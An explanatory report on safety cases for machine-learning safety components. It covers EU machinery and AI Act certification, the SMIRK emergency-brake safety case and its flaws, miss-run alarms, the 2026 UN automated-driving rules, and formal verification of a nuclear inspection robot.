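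| Unit verification (module G) | The individual product and its documentation | Documents how that unit meets the requirements |

Module H focuses on the company's procedures, so it has the same weakness as a checklist. A safety case is most useful under the other two routes, where the examiner has to judge a particular product.

The factory can easily keep later units identical to the sample, since it only has to copy the network's file. Retraining is harder to handle. Under the regulation, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" takes on the duties of a manufacturer. But the term covers only changes that the original manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and only if the added danger requires new guards or similar protection. A planned retraining is not a substantial modification even if it makes the camera worse at detecting people, so the safety case needs its own update trigger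 for retraining.

The regulation sets strict rules on the independence of notified bodies. They may not design, sell, use or advise on the products they assess, and their senior managers' pay may not depend on the number or results of their assessments. Their capacity and competence are more doubtful. Locherer and colleagues cite a possible shortage of notified bodies for AI safety components and question whether existing ones can assess them.

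### One assessment instead of two

Locherer and colleagues also describe a second stage, under the AI Act. The notified body would review the technical documentation with access to the datasets, and could call for more evidence, access to the model and retraining if it found shortcomings. The manufacturer would then sign a single declaration covering both laws.

That part of their account is out of date. In July 2026 the European Union's Digital Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of Annex I to the AI Act. Very little of the Act still applies directly to AI safety components in machinery: mainly the classification rule in Article 6(1), a new article on testing in real-world conditions, and Articles 102 to 112, most of which amend other laws. According to EUROGIP, the manufacturer in principle no longer needs a separate assessment under the AI Act.

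The Commission must instead write AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Under the legal wording reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, they must reflect the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 9 to 15, and its articles on quality management, logs, post-market monitoring and serious incident reporting. The list does not include the provisions that gave notified bodies access to datasets and models. Unless the Commission adds something similar, an examiner will have to rely on the powers in the machinery procedures.

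This leaves about eighteen months in which the Machinery Regulation applies without the new AI requirements. Its general requirements are still useful for a camera. An error in the control logic must not lead to a hazardous situation. The machine must be able to identify its safety software at any time, and a log must show the versions uploaded in the past five years. Self-evolving systems with some autonomy must also keep data on their safety-related decisions for a year. Until machinery standards for AI exist, a manufacturer can use the AI Act's harmonised standards to gain a presumption of conformity.

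Industry and worker-safety advocates disagree about the change. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement from a technology industry association, welcomed it and put the duplicated first-year cost for a typical small or medium-sized company at up to €600,000. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* calls the decision concerning, because workers can die if the AI that protects them fails. EUROGIP takes a middle position, saying that the EU means to reorganise the duties and that the result will depend on what the Commission writes. The saving is more certain than the effect on safety, because the saving comes from removing a procedure, while the level of protection depends on requirements that manufacturers have not yet seen.

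### What an assessor should be able to do

Neither law requires a safety case. Locherer and colleagues propose one anyway, as the document that would let a notified body reach a decision with limited time and staff. They want it to have four properties:

- The assessor can readily see that the risk is tolerable, without testing the complete system.
- The assessor can judge whether the safety case is sufficient by examining claims, argument steps and evidence in isolation.
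- Gaps in the argument or the evidence are easy to spot.
- If the argument has no flaws, the assessor can be confident that the system is fit to certify.

To achieve this, the manufacturer has to build the safety case during development, using tools and methods that assessors already know. The claims must turn each safety requirement into a measurable property of the network. An outsider must be able to check the assumptions about the model and its surroundings, and each step from evidence to claim must withstand scrutiny. The paper therefore advises companies to start with simple models and small networks.

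There is good reason to want more than a standard test for a network. Some test procedures for sensors use a black cylinder as the object to detect. A conventional sensor detects the cylinder by a physical principle that engineers understand, but a network could learn to recognise the cylinder itself and pass every time, which would be little evidence that it can detect people. The paper suggests that certifiers could build representative test data that the manufacturer has never seen, supervise projects closely during development, or approve a set of well-understood models. Unseen test data addresses memorised tests most directly, though someone would have to replace the data as manufacturers learned what it contained.

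The proposal is still a concept, and Locherer and colleagues do not try it on a product or with a notified body. The second property is also risky, because examining the parts in isolation works only if someone also examines how they behave together. A published system shows what can go wrong.

### SMIRK from hazard to test result

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a full safety case for the learned part of an emergency brake for cars, published with its code and data. Researchers at RISE, a Swedish research institute, built the brake, called SMIRK, with industrial partners. It runs only in a simulator. Cars are outside the Machinery Regulation, but the technical problem is close to that of the factory camera, and manufacturers seldom publish this much.

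The team followed AMLAS, a University of York method for building safety cases for machine learning. AMLAS has six stages and requires 34 artefacts, from the description of the operating conditions to the log of erroneous behaviour. Argument diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation connect the artefacts.

SMIRK's radar tracks objects ahead and calculates the time to collision. When that falls below four seconds, a neural network checks the latest camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network checks whether the image is too different from the training data, and simple rules reject physically impossible detections, such as flying pedestrians. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes at full power.

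The team identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which could be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which the team called ghost braking. That can be fatal too, and the driver cannot counteract it.

| Link | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | SMIRK misses a pedestrian and does not brake |
| System requirement | Brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent |
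| Requirement on the learned component | Identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios when the time to collision is below 4 seconds |
| Measurable limit | A miss rate of no more than 7% within 50 metres |
| Data requirements | Images of every type of pedestrian in the operating conditions, at distances from 10 to 100 metres |
| Result for the detector alone | 165 misses over 92,592 images, or 0.18% |
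| Result with the monitor for unfamiliar inputs | 2,927 misses over the same images, or 3.2% |

The data came from 4,928 simulated scenarios in which one of eight human figures crossed the road or walked along it, plus 100 with a sphere, cube, cone, pyramid or cylinder. The team trained the networks on three of the human figures and used two more for its own tests. It kept the last three, a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker, for a final verification by engineers who had not helped develop the model. The results are therefore much more informative than a test on the training figures would have been.

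The weakest part of the safety case is the 7% miss rate it allows. Borg and colleagues took a 93% accuracy threshold from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance, and followed an earlier study in setting the limit on misses. They then confirmed that SMIRK could meet the threshold. They do not calculate how many people a car with a 7% miss rate would hit, or explain why that number would be acceptable. The limit therefore makes the requirement testable but does not connect it to the risk.

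### What the monitor cost

The second network, the monitor, is an autoencoder. It compresses an image and then rebuilds it, but the result is accurate only for images similar to those it was trained on. If the rebuilt image differs too much from the original, SMIRK treats the object as unfamiliar and does not brake for it.

The team needed the monitor because the detector alone exceeded the limit for ghost braking. The requirement allowed false detections within 80 metres in at most 0.1% of images, and the detector produced 330 over 158,066 images, about 0.21%. With the monitor, the number fell to 23, or 0.015%. SMIRK then rejected every cube and pyramid, and most of the remaining false detections were poorly fitting boxes around distant children.

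The trade-off was an almost eighteenfold increase in misses within 50 metres. The overall miss rate of 3.2% is still below 7%. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but their detailed results do not support this.

The monitor added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were of the construction worker. Each of the three figures went through the same scenarios, so the worker appears in about 30,700 of the images at that range and has a miss rate of more than 8%, above the limit. Borg and colleagues checked the limits separately only for children, whom they considered the most difficult group, and children passed with 0.81%. The monitor probably worked as intended, because the three figures used for training were a man in casual clothes, a woman in business-casual clothes and a man in a business suit, so a construction worker was unfamiliar. But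 SMIRK is also required to identify pedestrians whatever their appearance, and drivers may meet people working on roads.

The second problem is a mismatch between a requirement and its test. The requirement allows SMIRK to miss a pedestrian in two or more images in at most 1% of sequences of five consecutive images, but the test report applies a limit of 3%. With the monitor, the result was 2.3%, so SMIRK passed the test but failed the requirement. The detector alone, at 0.13%, would have met both limits. Tracing the test limit back to the requirement would have revealed the discrepancy, and outsiders can do this because the team published everything.

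An assessor who examined each piece of evidence separately could have overlooked the first problem. The detector rarely misses anyone, and the monitor rejects every shape it should. The failure appears only when someone tests the two together and breaks down the results by type of pedestrian.

The team also ran the whole system in 25 pedestrian scenarios. It braked in all of them, as soon as the time to collision fell below four seconds, but two ended in a collision. In one, a pedestrian started 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 16 metres a second, and braking barely reduced the speed. In the other, the car slowed from 11 to about 3 metres a second before impact. Both count as passes because the test was whether SMIRK braked. The team then repeated all 25 scenarios with small random changes, again without a failure. By the arithmetic used for the tunnel, 50 independent runs without a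 failure would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 6%. These runs are weaker evidence because they are slight variations on 25 scenarios and so aren't independent.

### How far SMIRK's safety case reaches

The safety case applies to ideal conditions: a simple rural road in clear daylight, a speed of at most 70 kilometres an hour, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. The background hardly varies apart from moving clouds, and each scene contains only what the team put there. The objects that might cause ghost braking are five geometric shapes, whereas those on a real road would be far more varied. All the pedestrians share one radar signature, and Borg and colleagues accept that more realistic signatures might have changed the results. The safety case does not cover deliberate attacks.

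At distances under 10 metres, the monitor could not reliably distinguish a cylinder from a person, so the team switched it off at that range.

Borg and colleagues state that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. They expect its requirements to carry over to real cars better than its data and deployment tests. They published it partly so that others could use it to study how a safety case changes when the operating conditions widen. The industrial partners were so worried about liability that the team removed most of the records of which partner had contributed what. Readers can therefore trace the published safety case to the code and the data, but often not to the organisation responsible for them.

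### Five misses in a row

SMIRK's monitor reacts to single images and does not check whether the claims in the safety case still hold. A safety performance indicator does check this. The term comes from UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products built around the safety case. Locherer and colleagues distinguish safety performance indicators from ordinary performance indicators, which measure a property, such as the share of people a detector finds, without testing a claim in the safety case.

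For a person detector, they suggest counting successive misses and raising an alarm after, for example, five. The manufacturer then looks for the cause and changes the system if necessary. They do not work out what five misses in a row would prove, but a simple example can show this.

Suppose the safety case for the factory camera contains the claim that the detector misses a visible person in 1% of frames. Suppose it also assumes that the frames are independent, so that a miss in one frame makes a miss in the next no more likely. The probability of five misses in a row is then

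0.01⁵ = 0.0000000001, or 1 in 10 billion.

At 30 frames a second, the camera sees 864,000 frames in eight hours. Even if someone is in view the whole time, the expected number of such runs is about

864,000 × 0.0000000001 ≈ 0.00009.

That is one run in more than 11,000 eight-hour shifts. If a run occurs in the first month, the assumptions are almost certainly wrong. Either the miss rate is much higher than 1% or the misses come in clusters. If the measured average miss rate is still about 1%, the independence assumption is wrong.

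The average miss rate can look acceptable even when misses are clustered, because a short cluster barely changes it. Suppose the camera fails to detect anyone crouching behind a pallet, and this happens for ten seconds in every hour. Those 300 frames are less than 0.3% of the hour's 108,000. Even with another 0.5% of misses scattered through the rest, the camera meets its 1% claim while a person next to a moving robot arm goes undetected for ten seconds at a time.

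SMIRK has a rule that produces such clusters. Once the monitor has rejected an object, SMIRK keeps rejecting it whatever later images show, so one mistaken rejection causes misses for the rest of the encounter. A miss rate of 3.2% per image could mean that SMIRK occasionally misses each person briefly, or that it misses a few people entirely. The second is much more dangerous, and the concentration of misses on the construction worker suggests it.

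After an alarm, the manufacturer should probably replace the claim about frames with one about people, for example about the share of approaches in which the arm stops in time. The tunnel claim took this form, which does not depend on how misses are spread over frames.

The threshold also needs a justification. Five frames last a sixth of a second, in which someone walking at 1.6 metres a second covers about 27 centimetres. If the arm can still stop within the remaining distance, a run of five shows that the argument is wrong before anyone gets hurt. If it can't, the alarm comes too late and the threshold should be lower. Locherer and colleagues offer five only as an example, so each manufacturer would have to work out its own number from the machine's speed and the distance at which it must react.

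### Finding out about a miss

The alarm has the same problem as the tunnel camera, because a detector cannot log the people it fails to detect. Locherer and colleagues do not explain how the running system would count its misses, and the indicator cannot work without a way to count them.

The easiest way to find missed detections is to look for gaps. If the camera detects a person in one frame, loses them for five and detects them again a short distance away, software can infer that the person was there throughout. This method can't catch the worst case, in which the camera never detects the person at all.

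A second sensor can cover some of those cases. The factory gate had a pressure sensor on its edge, and a robot cell could have a pressure mat on the floor. If the mat registers 200 people in a month and the camera misses 2 of them, the camera's miss rate is about 1%. This estimate is reliable only if the two sensors fail for unrelated reasons. Someone who steps over the mat and crouches behind a pallet does not appear in either record. SMIRK's radar is less useful because it detects objects without distinguishing people from traffic cones, so when the radar and camera disagree, the system may have missed a pedestrian or correctly decided not to brake.

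How much a monitor for unfamiliar inputs can help depends on where it is in the chain. SMIRK's monitor receives an image only after the detector has found a pedestrian in it, so it can overrule a detection but can't reveal a person the detector missed. A monitor that examined every image could at least warn that conditions had changed. The team tried giving its autoencoder the whole image, and early results were promising for large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog. The approach didn't work for single objects because the background outweighed them.

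Staff can also supply the missing information by reviewing a random sample of recordings, which is slow but does not depend on a sensor having detected anything. Someone can also walk up to the machine every morning and check that it stops. The Machinery Regulation already requires manufacturers, where applicable, to let users test the safety functions. If the machine stopped every time in about 250 walks over a year, that would support a miss rate below roughly 1.2%, though only for people who approach the way the tester does.

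The last source, accident and near-miss reports, is the least satisfactory because someone has already been in danger. Some machines must keep decision data for a year, so an investigator who knows when a person was hit can check in how many frames the detector missed them beforehand. But the regulation requires those records so that a manufacturer can prove conformity when an authority asks, and it does not oblige anyone to search them for runs of misses in the meantime.

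Few organisations seem to have combined these pieces. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of how developers put principles such as safety and accountability into practice in running systems. It found many tools for detecting drift, logging decisions and recording where a model came from, but few that connect what happens at runtime to the evidence of compliance. Many of the studies present designs or prototypes, and fewer test them in realistic use. The review also notes that a model can deteriorate while routine measurements such as processor and memory use stay normal, so a factory's usual maintenance screens would not reveal the problem.

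Data ownership is a further obstacle for machinery. The manufacturer is responsible for the safety case, but the recordings come from the customer's factory and often show its workers. Locherer and colleagues warn that the necessary monitoring and update infrastructure "might not always be possible or desirable", and that smaller companies may struggle with the cost of qualified tools and processes. A manufacturer that wants to use the five-miss alarm should therefore specify in the sales contract who reviews the recordings and who reports a run of misses.

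## Driverless vehicles under the United Nations rules of 2026

Unlike the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, the United Nations rules for driverless vehicles require manufacturers to write a safety case. On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems, the hardware and software that can do all the driving under stated conditions. The rules cover vehicles whether or not they need a person ready to take over, but exclude driver aids such as adaptive cruise control.

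A manufacturer must show that its system is free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", but the rules do not define either standard numerically. In March 2026 the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told delegates that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises UN papers on vehicle regulation, includes the session record in *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

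### Two instruments and their dates

The two texts share their technical content but belong to different treaties, because countries control vehicles in different ways. In the EU, an authority must approve each type of vehicle before anyone may sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) mostly steps in once the vehicles are on the road. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains how the two texts differ in legal effect.

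| | UN Regulation 185 | Global Technical Regulation 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Users include | EU, Japan, South Korea | United States, China, Canada |
| Legal effect | Binding on countries that apply it | A template for national law |
| Who reviews the safety case | The authority that approves the vehicle type | An assessor, depending on national law |
| Recognition abroad | Other participating countries accept the approval | Left to each country |
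| Takes effect | About 30 January 2027, unless too many countries object | When a country adopts it into national law |

The official notice of Regulation 185 from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of that period. A country may also agree to the regulation but decline to apply it from that date. Several press reports gave an earlier date for entry into force. UN News expected it in roughly a month in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, and ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gave late July 2026, which is when the objection period began.

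The June vote alone made the Global Technical Regulation official, but the regulation does not bind manufacturers by itself. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each party to the 1998 Agreement should then start the process of incorporating some or all of it, or explain in writing why it cannot. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) predicts that the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations. China's mandatory standard, published on 30 July 2026, applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

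### What the manufacturer has to produce

Much of the detailed commentary dates from February 2026, when NHTSA consulted the public on the January draft. The drafting group then made mostly minor changes. The fullest account is by a critic, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers in the United States.

The manufacturer first needs a safety management system, meaning the procedures, responsibilities and records through which a company controls risk. It must cover development, production, deployment and use on the road, and extend to suppliers. Internal and external auditors check it periodically. Under draft guidance, the approval authority should check that the company's safety policy sets objectives, recognises the risks of automated driving, describes who is responsible for safety and shows evidence of commitment, according to GlobalAutoRegs.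 Auditing this system can reveal that nobody is responsible for a known hazard, but not whether a particular car brakes in time, so each automated driving feature also needs its own safety case.

The safety case has three main parts:

- **System description.** This sets out how the system works and its operational design domain, the conditions in which it may drive, such as road types, speeds, weather and light. It also explains what the system does after a failure, for example switching to a back-up component or stopping the vehicle.
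- **Safety concept.** This explains how the design deals with the hazards that the manufacturer has found.
- **Argument.** Claims, argument steps and evidence must show that the remaining risk is not unreasonable, including in "reasonably foreseeable" situations.

An independent reviewer must examine the safety case. The Alliance points out that the draft does not specify whether the reviewer may work for the manufacturer or what qualifications the reviewer needs.

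It also criticizes the text for mixing the safety case with a case for compliance with individual rules. The factory gate's supplier kept these two arguments in separate files. The criticism is fair, because one rule requires immediate feedback when someone tries to switch the system on, and a slow on-screen message might break that rule without putting anyone in danger.

Evidence has to come from simulation, test tracks and real roads. For simulation, the manufacturer must show that the tools are credible before anyone relies on their results. An amendment from June 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, requires the manufacturer to document what each set of tools covers and its limits. The authority also examines the tools. The January draft also required the manufacturer to document the qualifications of individual simulation staff, which the Alliance considers excessive. Agreement between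 simulated and measured results is better evidence of the tools' credibility than staff qualifications are, but someone competent still has to decide how much disagreement is tolerable.

The authority can then run its own tests, known as confirmatory tests. In guidance proposed by the European Commission and summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the assessor uses the system description and the claims in the safety case to choose scenarios. The tests may take place inside the operational design domain, at its edge or outside it. Under the Global Technical Regulation, each country decides whether to run them.

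### From "unreasonable risk" to a parked van

A hypothetical driverless robotaxi carries passengers around one town, where people step out from behind parked delivery vans. To argue that the risk is not unreasonable, the manufacturer has to decide what a competent and careful driver would do there. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* allows it to use a model of a reference driver, a comparison based on driving behaviour, or both, as long as it explains its method. The guidance does not presume that any single approach is better.

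The choice can decide whether the robotaxi passes. Suppose the reference driver passes the van at 30 km/h (8.33 metres a second), takes one second to react and then slows by 7 metres a second every second. This driver stops in

8.33 × 1 + 8.33² / (2 × 7) ≈ 13.3 metres.

The robotaxi reacts in half a second and brakes equally hard, so from the same 30 km/h it stops in about 9.1 metres, a much shorter distance than the model driver needs. But a careful driver might slow to 20 km/h beside a van that hides the pavement, and would then stop in 7.8 metres even with a one-second reaction. The robotaxi fails this comparison at 30 km/h and would have to slow to about 27 km/h to match. Both models describe a competent driver, but only the second describes a careful one too, so the manufacturer should use the second model unless it can explain why not.

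| Link | Content for the robotaxi |
|---|---|
| Requirement | The system is free from unreasonable risk |
| Narrower requirements | It detects and responds to relevant objects, and its driving does not cause a collision |
| Claim | Beside parked vans, software version 7.2 stops within 7.8 metres once a pedestrian comes into view |
| Track evidence | 120 runs in which a dummy moves out from behind a van, on wet and dry surfaces |
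| Simulation evidence | 50,000 variations of walking speed, direction, light and van position |
| Road evidence | 200,000 km in the town with a safety driver, recording where and how people step out |
| In-service measure | Weekly number of stops that end less than a metre from a pedestrian |
| Update trigger | Seven such stops in one week, a new software version or a new district |

A record of 120 independent track runs without a failure supports a failure rate below about 2.5%, by the arithmetic used for the tunnel camera. With 50,000 simulated runs without a failure, the limit falls to about 0.006%, but only for the simulated town. To apply this limit to the real town, the manufacturer needs a further claim, that the simulator predicts real stops accurately. It can test this claim by repeating the 120 track runs in the simulator and comparing the stopping distances. If the simulator cannot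 reproduce low sun on a wet windscreen, the manufacturer should note this in the record of the simulator's limits and must get the evidence for those conditions from the track or the road.

The road data show whether the simulated pedestrians move like the town's real ones, including children who run and people pushing prams. They may also reveal a hazard that nobody thought to simulate, such as a van door opening into the lane.

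A robotaxi that meets the claim may still hit someone who steps out four metres ahead, as a human driver might. The rules require the system to try to make a crash it cannot avoid less severe, but they also state that its driving "shall not cause a collision". The Alliance calls this an absolute demand that no driving system could meet, given the limits set by braking and other people's behaviour. Compliance depends largely on what "cause" means, so the safety case should state how the manufacturer decides whether the robotaxi caused a crash.

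For the in-service measure, suppose the evidence predicts an average of two very close stops a week across the fleet. If they occur independently, the chance of seven or more in a week is about 0.45%, so a threshold of seven would produce a false alarm about once every four years. Seven in one week would therefore be a good reason to re-examine the claim. The measure is a safety performance indicator and, like the factory camera's alarm, can miss people the system never detected.

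The European Commission has begun testing such indicators on recorded driving. Its researchers used a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes to see how well simple measures separate crashes from normal driving. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and the time to collision 0.832, GlobalAutoRegs reports. These scores are encouraging, and a car can calculate both measures continuously. But manufacturers can't tell from the scores how many close calls to expect from a particular fleet, so each still has to set a threshold.

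### Reporting what happens on the road

After deployment, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles, investigate safety problems and report them to the authority. Each vehicle also needs a data storage system that investigators can read in a standard format. The American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) describes three layers of reporting: timely notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on wider trends. In the United States, by comparison, a standing order requires companies to report crashes that meet specified criteria within five calendar days and other crashes of automated vehicles monthly, according to NHTSA.

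The thresholds for a reportable event include an injury that needs medical attention and damage that requires a tow. The Alliance objects that the injury threshold could cover someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy, and that an automated car can need a tow after minor damage to a sensor leaves it unable to drive. Both examples are plausible, and they also support recording severity in each report, since a cluster of minor collisions could be the first sign of a fault in detection.

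Consumer Reports says crash counts mean little without the distance travelled, and it wants reports to include that distance. Five injuries in a month would be alarming for a fleet that drove 10,000 km, but much less so for one that drove 10 million km.

Reportable events include more than crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, draft guidance on maintenance problems gives the example of a repairer who does not follow the manufacturer's instructions. In October 2026 the United Kingdom circulated a long list of faults in the adopted texts, including a logically inconsistent definition of "critical occurrence", missing rows in the reporting templates and undefined units. Two manufacturers could therefore interpret the same event differently, and their figures would then not be comparable.

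A report apparently does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to revise its safety case. Sidley describes a duty for the company to use what it learns to refine the hazards it has identified, which should lead to a revision if the company follows its own procedures. But the European Commission's proposed amendments of October 2026 add explicit feedback loops from findings to corrective action and to a review of the approval, which suggests that the rules do not already contain them. In its comments on the draft, the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) likewise asked NHTSA to add periodic updates of the safety case based on operating data.

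The link is tighter before approval. If a system helped to cause a collision during real-world or confirmatory testing, guidance proposed by the engineering society SAE would require the manufacturer to find the root cause and show how it had dealt with that cause before approval. After approval, the same collision would go through the reporting process. A manufacturer can close this gap voluntarily by writing update triggers into its safety management system, where auditors can check whether anyone acts on them. However, the Alliance notes that the draft does not set how often audits take place.

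### Software updates and unfinished guidance

A robotaxi may receive new software many times a year. Under the rules, the manufacturer is expected to manage safety throughout the vehicle's life, and a separate regulation, UN Regulation 156, covers the management of software updates. The rules do not specify how large a change must be before the authority has to review the safety case again. In spring 2026, the drafting group listed "system updates and thresholds" among its future work.

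Outside the group, AAMVA wants clear procedures for managing changes to the software or the operational design domain, but the Alliance wants to avoid full recertification for small changes and warns that heavy documentation could slow safety improvements. A traceable safety case would help both, because the manufacturer could show, for example, that the braking evidence still holds after a new passenger display is added.

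This works only if the manufacturer can tell what a change affects. Japan raised the problem in October 2026 in a paper on "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to driving decisions. The paper listed limited visibility into the model's decisions, poor reproducibility and difficulty finding the root cause of an accident. Retraining such a model to recognise a new road sign might alter how it brakes for pedestrians. The manufacturer would have to retest both sign recognition and pedestrian braking unless it had good evidence that the braking was unaffected.

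A guidance and interpretation document is meant to explain how to apply the rules without adding obligations. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes a plan to restructure it for a meeting in September 2026, and requests to change it were on the agenda again in October. Some of the proposed text is useful. For example, an assessor would judge whether the tests are broad enough by considering the operating environment, types of scenario, driving skills and rules of the road together, because none of these is enough alone. The proposals differ on sample sizes. One encourages manufacturers to justify the number of test participants with calculations, while another removes the references to user numbers and statistical methods from the text on testing how users respond when asked to take over.

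The regulation itself has gaps in traceability. The United Kingdom found requirements that no assessment provision covers, which resemble claims without evidence. It also found assessment provisions that match no requirement, which resemble orphan code in aviation. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the drafting group plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final proposals due by January 2029.

### Arguments or fixed tests

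Real traffic is too varied to be covered by a driving test with set manoeuvres and a pass mark for each, which is the regulators' best reason for not relying on one. A car can pass all twenty manoeuvres in a test and fail at one that the test leaves out, and a manufacturer can tune its software to those twenty.

Driving more kilometres does not solve the problem either. To support a claim of fewer than one death per 100 million km at 95% confidence, a fleet would need to drive about 300 million km without a fatal crash. A hundred robotaxis, each driving 200 km a day, would take about 41 years to cover that distance, and a major software update could make much of that record irrelevant. A safety case can combine this limited experience with track tests, simulation and design analysis. AAMVA supports this approach partly for setting out what a vehicle must achieve without prescribing sensors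 or algorithms.

The critics' strongest point is the Alliance's claim that "No jurisdiction currently possesses the technical capacity" to assess safety cases in the depth that the draft envisages. The Alliance adds that the draft sets no timetable for the review, no way to resolve disagreements and no appeal. The Alliance, whose members would be under review, concludes that the United States should rely on audits and enforcement and avoid any approval before deployment. It nevertheless urged the American delegation to vote for the rules.

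Consumer Reports shares the worry about unreviewed arguments but draws the opposite conclusion. It warns that without independent evaluation, a safety case could become a documentation exercise in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its system is safe enough. It wants independent experts or the regulator to check the claims, and existing federal safety standards to stay in force alongside the safety case.

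Both organisations also want measurable criteria to replace or supplement the comparison with a human driver. They are right that the robotaxi's result should not depend on an unexamined choice between two model drivers. But the Alliance itself cites NHTSA's admission that the data, methods and metrics for performance standards do not yet exist. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants fixed tests now, because a poorly chosen pass mark would give a clear result without showing whether the vehicle is safe.

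The rules partly address the concern about authorities' skill. An authority can audit the company, question the independent reviewer's findings and run its own tests. It can test whether a robotaxi stops for a dummy placed behind a van even if the authority hasn't mastered the whole safety argument. The draft UN Regulation also contained a paragraph on the competence of approval authorities. When Switzerland asked whether this covered authorities that receive an approval from abroad, the United Kingdom replied that it covered only those that grant one, according to the session record in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A country may therefore have to accept a vehicle based on another country's judgement, and one lenient authority could weaken protection in many places.

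Secrecy makes errors harder to catch. Car companies have strong commercial reasons not to publish as much as SMIRK's developers did, and the Alliance wants all reviewers to sign confidentiality agreements. It also wants legal protection for internal safety analyses, because it fears that plaintiffs in American courts will use safety documents against those who wrote them. Without some protection, engineers may hesitate to write down doubts that a good safety case should record. AAMVA's proposal to publish summaries would help the public understand what a manufacturer claims, but a summary would probably not expose an error like SMIRK's mismatched test limit.

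Countries can combine fixed tests with safety cases. A few fixed tests could screen out systems with obvious faults before an authority spends months reviewing the safety case. China's delegate described national rules that build on the UN draft and add more detailed provisions. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and safety management systems, and is accepting comments until 31 July 2027.

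## Updating safety arguments by software: an inspection robot and a cybersecurity law

A manufacturer that updates its robotaxis has to work out which parts of the safety case still hold. Doing this by hand is slow. For example, an air traffic control safety case can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, as Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) note in *LLMs as Judges*.

Software can help update a safety case if its developers store it as data instead of prose. Each claim, argument step and piece of evidence then has its own identifier, and a program can follow the links between them. The Object Management Group, a standards consortium, publishes a format for this called the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel. *Assurance Envelopes for Autonomous Coding Agents* (2026) lists tools that connect such files to engineering artefacts and formal proofs.

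### An inspection robot in a nuclear store

In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) built part of such a system around an example robot. The small wheeled vehicle patrols four points in a nuclear storage facility, measures the radiation at each and sends the readings to a remote station. It must visit the points in order, avoid known hot spots and end the mission if its battery runs low.

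A controller called the safety wrapper checks commands before they reach the motors. In Patrol mode, the robot drives at full speed. If radiation passes a first threshold, the wrapper switches to Caution mode, slows the robot and ignores the operator's commands. Above a second threshold, the wrapper switches to Emergency Retrieval mode, and the robot halts until someone recovers it. The robot has no machine learning, so it avoids the break in traceability that a trained network causes. The researchers leave machine learning for later work.

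Before the robot is used, the team proves properties of its design. Engineers describe the controllers in RoboChart, a modelling language for robots, and a program called FDR4 explores every state that the model can reach. This method, model checking, covers sequences of events that no tester would think of trying. If a property fails, the program outputs the sequence that broke it. The team wrote eight properties:

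- The wrapper's behaviour is deterministic.
- The wrapper never gets stuck.
- The robot visits the points in order.
- Each radiation reading leads to the right speed command.
- The speed changes as soon as the robot detects a hazard.
- The wrapper blocks operator and navigation commands in Caution and Emergency Retrieval.
- Emergency Retrieval lasts until the mission ends.
- A low battery ends the mission.

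The published results table covers the first two properties. The wrapper's model has 209 states and 415 transitions, or 624 transitions when the analysis includes time. Both properties hold with or without time. This is strong evidence about the design, but it can't show that the radiation sensor is accurate or that the robot's code matches the model.

The second analysis calculates probabilities with PRISM, a model checker for systems with random events. It needs assumptions about the robot and the building.

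| Assumption | Value in the model |
|---|---|
| Chance of entering a forbidden zone on any move | 1% |
| Chance of warning-level radiation at the next point | 8% |
| Chance of critical radiation at the next point | 2% |
| Battery charge used per move | 20% in Patrol, 10% in Caution |
| Minimum charge for continuing | 30% |

The team defined 17 properties for this model. Eleven produce a number, such as the probability of success or the expected time in Caution mode. The other six are guarantees about the wrapper, for example that the speed is always zero in Emergency Retrieval.

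Some of the numbers are easy to check by hand. The robot makes at most four moves, so its chance of entering a forbidden zone is at most 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%. The model includes no limit for this probability, so someone still has to decide whether 3.9% is acceptable.

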